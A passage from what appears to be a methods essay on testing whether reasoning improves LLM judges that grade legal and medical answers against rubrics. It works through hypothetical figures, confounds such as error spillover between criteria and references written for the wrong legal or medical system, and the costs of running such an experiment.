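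Suppose that 400 of the checkable criteria need a calculation and 600 only need the judge to recall or look something up. Without a reference, reasoning adds 21 points on the calculations and 6 on the rest, which is consistent with both solve-and-compare and training-transfer. With a reference, reasoning adds 2 points on each. This favours solve-and-compare, as long as the calculation criteria still required the judge to follow several steps. If reasoning had still removed a much larger share of the errors on calculations than on the rest, training-transfer would have been the better explanation.

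Comparing criteria on which the lawyers agree equally would test the human-agreement explanation. Suppose all five agree on 800 of the checkable criteria and 300 of the subjective ones, and that reasoning adds 13 points on the first group and 4 on the second when the judge has no reference. If reasoning changes a fifth of the verdicts, chance would typically move the difference between these gains by about three points, so a difference of nine is unlikely to be luck. Disagreement among the lawyers can't explain it either, because they agree on every criterion in both groups. If the gains had been about equal, the human-agreement explanation would have passed its hardest test.

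The three-point gain on all 1,000 subjective criteria is about twice what chance would typically produce. A benchmark with 100 such criteria would almost certainly have been too small to detect it. The benchmark-composition explanation would therefore be right that a gain had been hidden, but it would be a quarter as large as the gain on checkable criteria.

### Confounds

Matching criteria by how much the lawyers agree brings back the problem of headroom. The lawyers will probably agree most on easy criteria, such as whether an opinion insults the client, and the judge may already get those right without reasoning. Researchers would also have to match criteria on the judge's accuracy without reasoning, which would leave fewer criteria to compare.

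An error on one criterion can also lower the score on another. An exam answer that overlooks Article 922 loses marks for its citations, and its analysis of the employer's liability will probably be wrong too. Chlapanis and colleagues told their judges not to deduct points for the same fault twice. But in their breakdown of six models, the average scores for cited articles and for analysis never differ by more than 0.3 points, while scores for facts are up to 1.8 points higher than those for articles. The judge may not have followed the instruction, or the models that cite the wrong law may also reason badly. *PLawBench* builds such a link into its rubric by giving credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the right order.

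A judge that reasons is more likely to notice a wrong deadline, and it may then mark the opinion down for tone as well. Because of this spillover, reasoning would falsely appear to have improved the judge's sense of tone if the lawyers also lowered their tone scores over the deadline, or to have worsened it if they scored tone separately.

Assessing each criterion in a separate call helps, but the judge could still check the deadline when asked only about tone. A stronger control is to make a copy of each opinion in which only the deadline is wrong. The judge's verdict on tone shouldn't change, with or without reasoning. Its verdict on the settlement advice might reasonably change, since a client who has missed the deadline has more reason to settle.

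Someone also has to decide which criteria are checkable, and should do so before seeing any results. Some of the model answers in *LEXam* can guide this decision, because they mark which points an answer must affirm or deny and which it may argue either way. One question concerns a contract that provides for arbitration "in Switzerland" without naming a city. The governing article of Swiss law is checkable, but the model answer describes some of the other points as disputed.

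A checkable criterion can still be wrong if its source is wrong or doesn't fit the setting. For example, a reply that gives another country's emergency number would be wrong in Japan, where the number is 119. When Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain machine translation, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% from grading noise alone. A reference written for the wrong legal or medical system would mislead a judge in the same way, and could make reasoning look harmful when the judge had correctly rejected the reference.

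### What the experiment would need

HealthBench's evaluation data already includes about 61,000 verdicts by physicians on 29,500 replies, or roughly two per reply. Having one model judge the same replies with thinking on and off, and reporting each criterion separately, would show whether thinking helps more on criteria where physicians agree more. *PRBench* (2025) provides public criteria for law and finance, written by experts and sorted into detailed categories, which could save researchers much of the work of writing new ones.

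The main expense would be the human labels. Each expert in *LEXam* needed about 10 hours to grade 50 answers. At that pace, five lawyers who each graded all 250 opinions once would need about 250 hours in total, and probably more because each opinion has eight criteria. The AI judges would cost very little by comparison. Wang, Jung and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on half of their dataset, more than 3,000 verdicts, for 88 cents.
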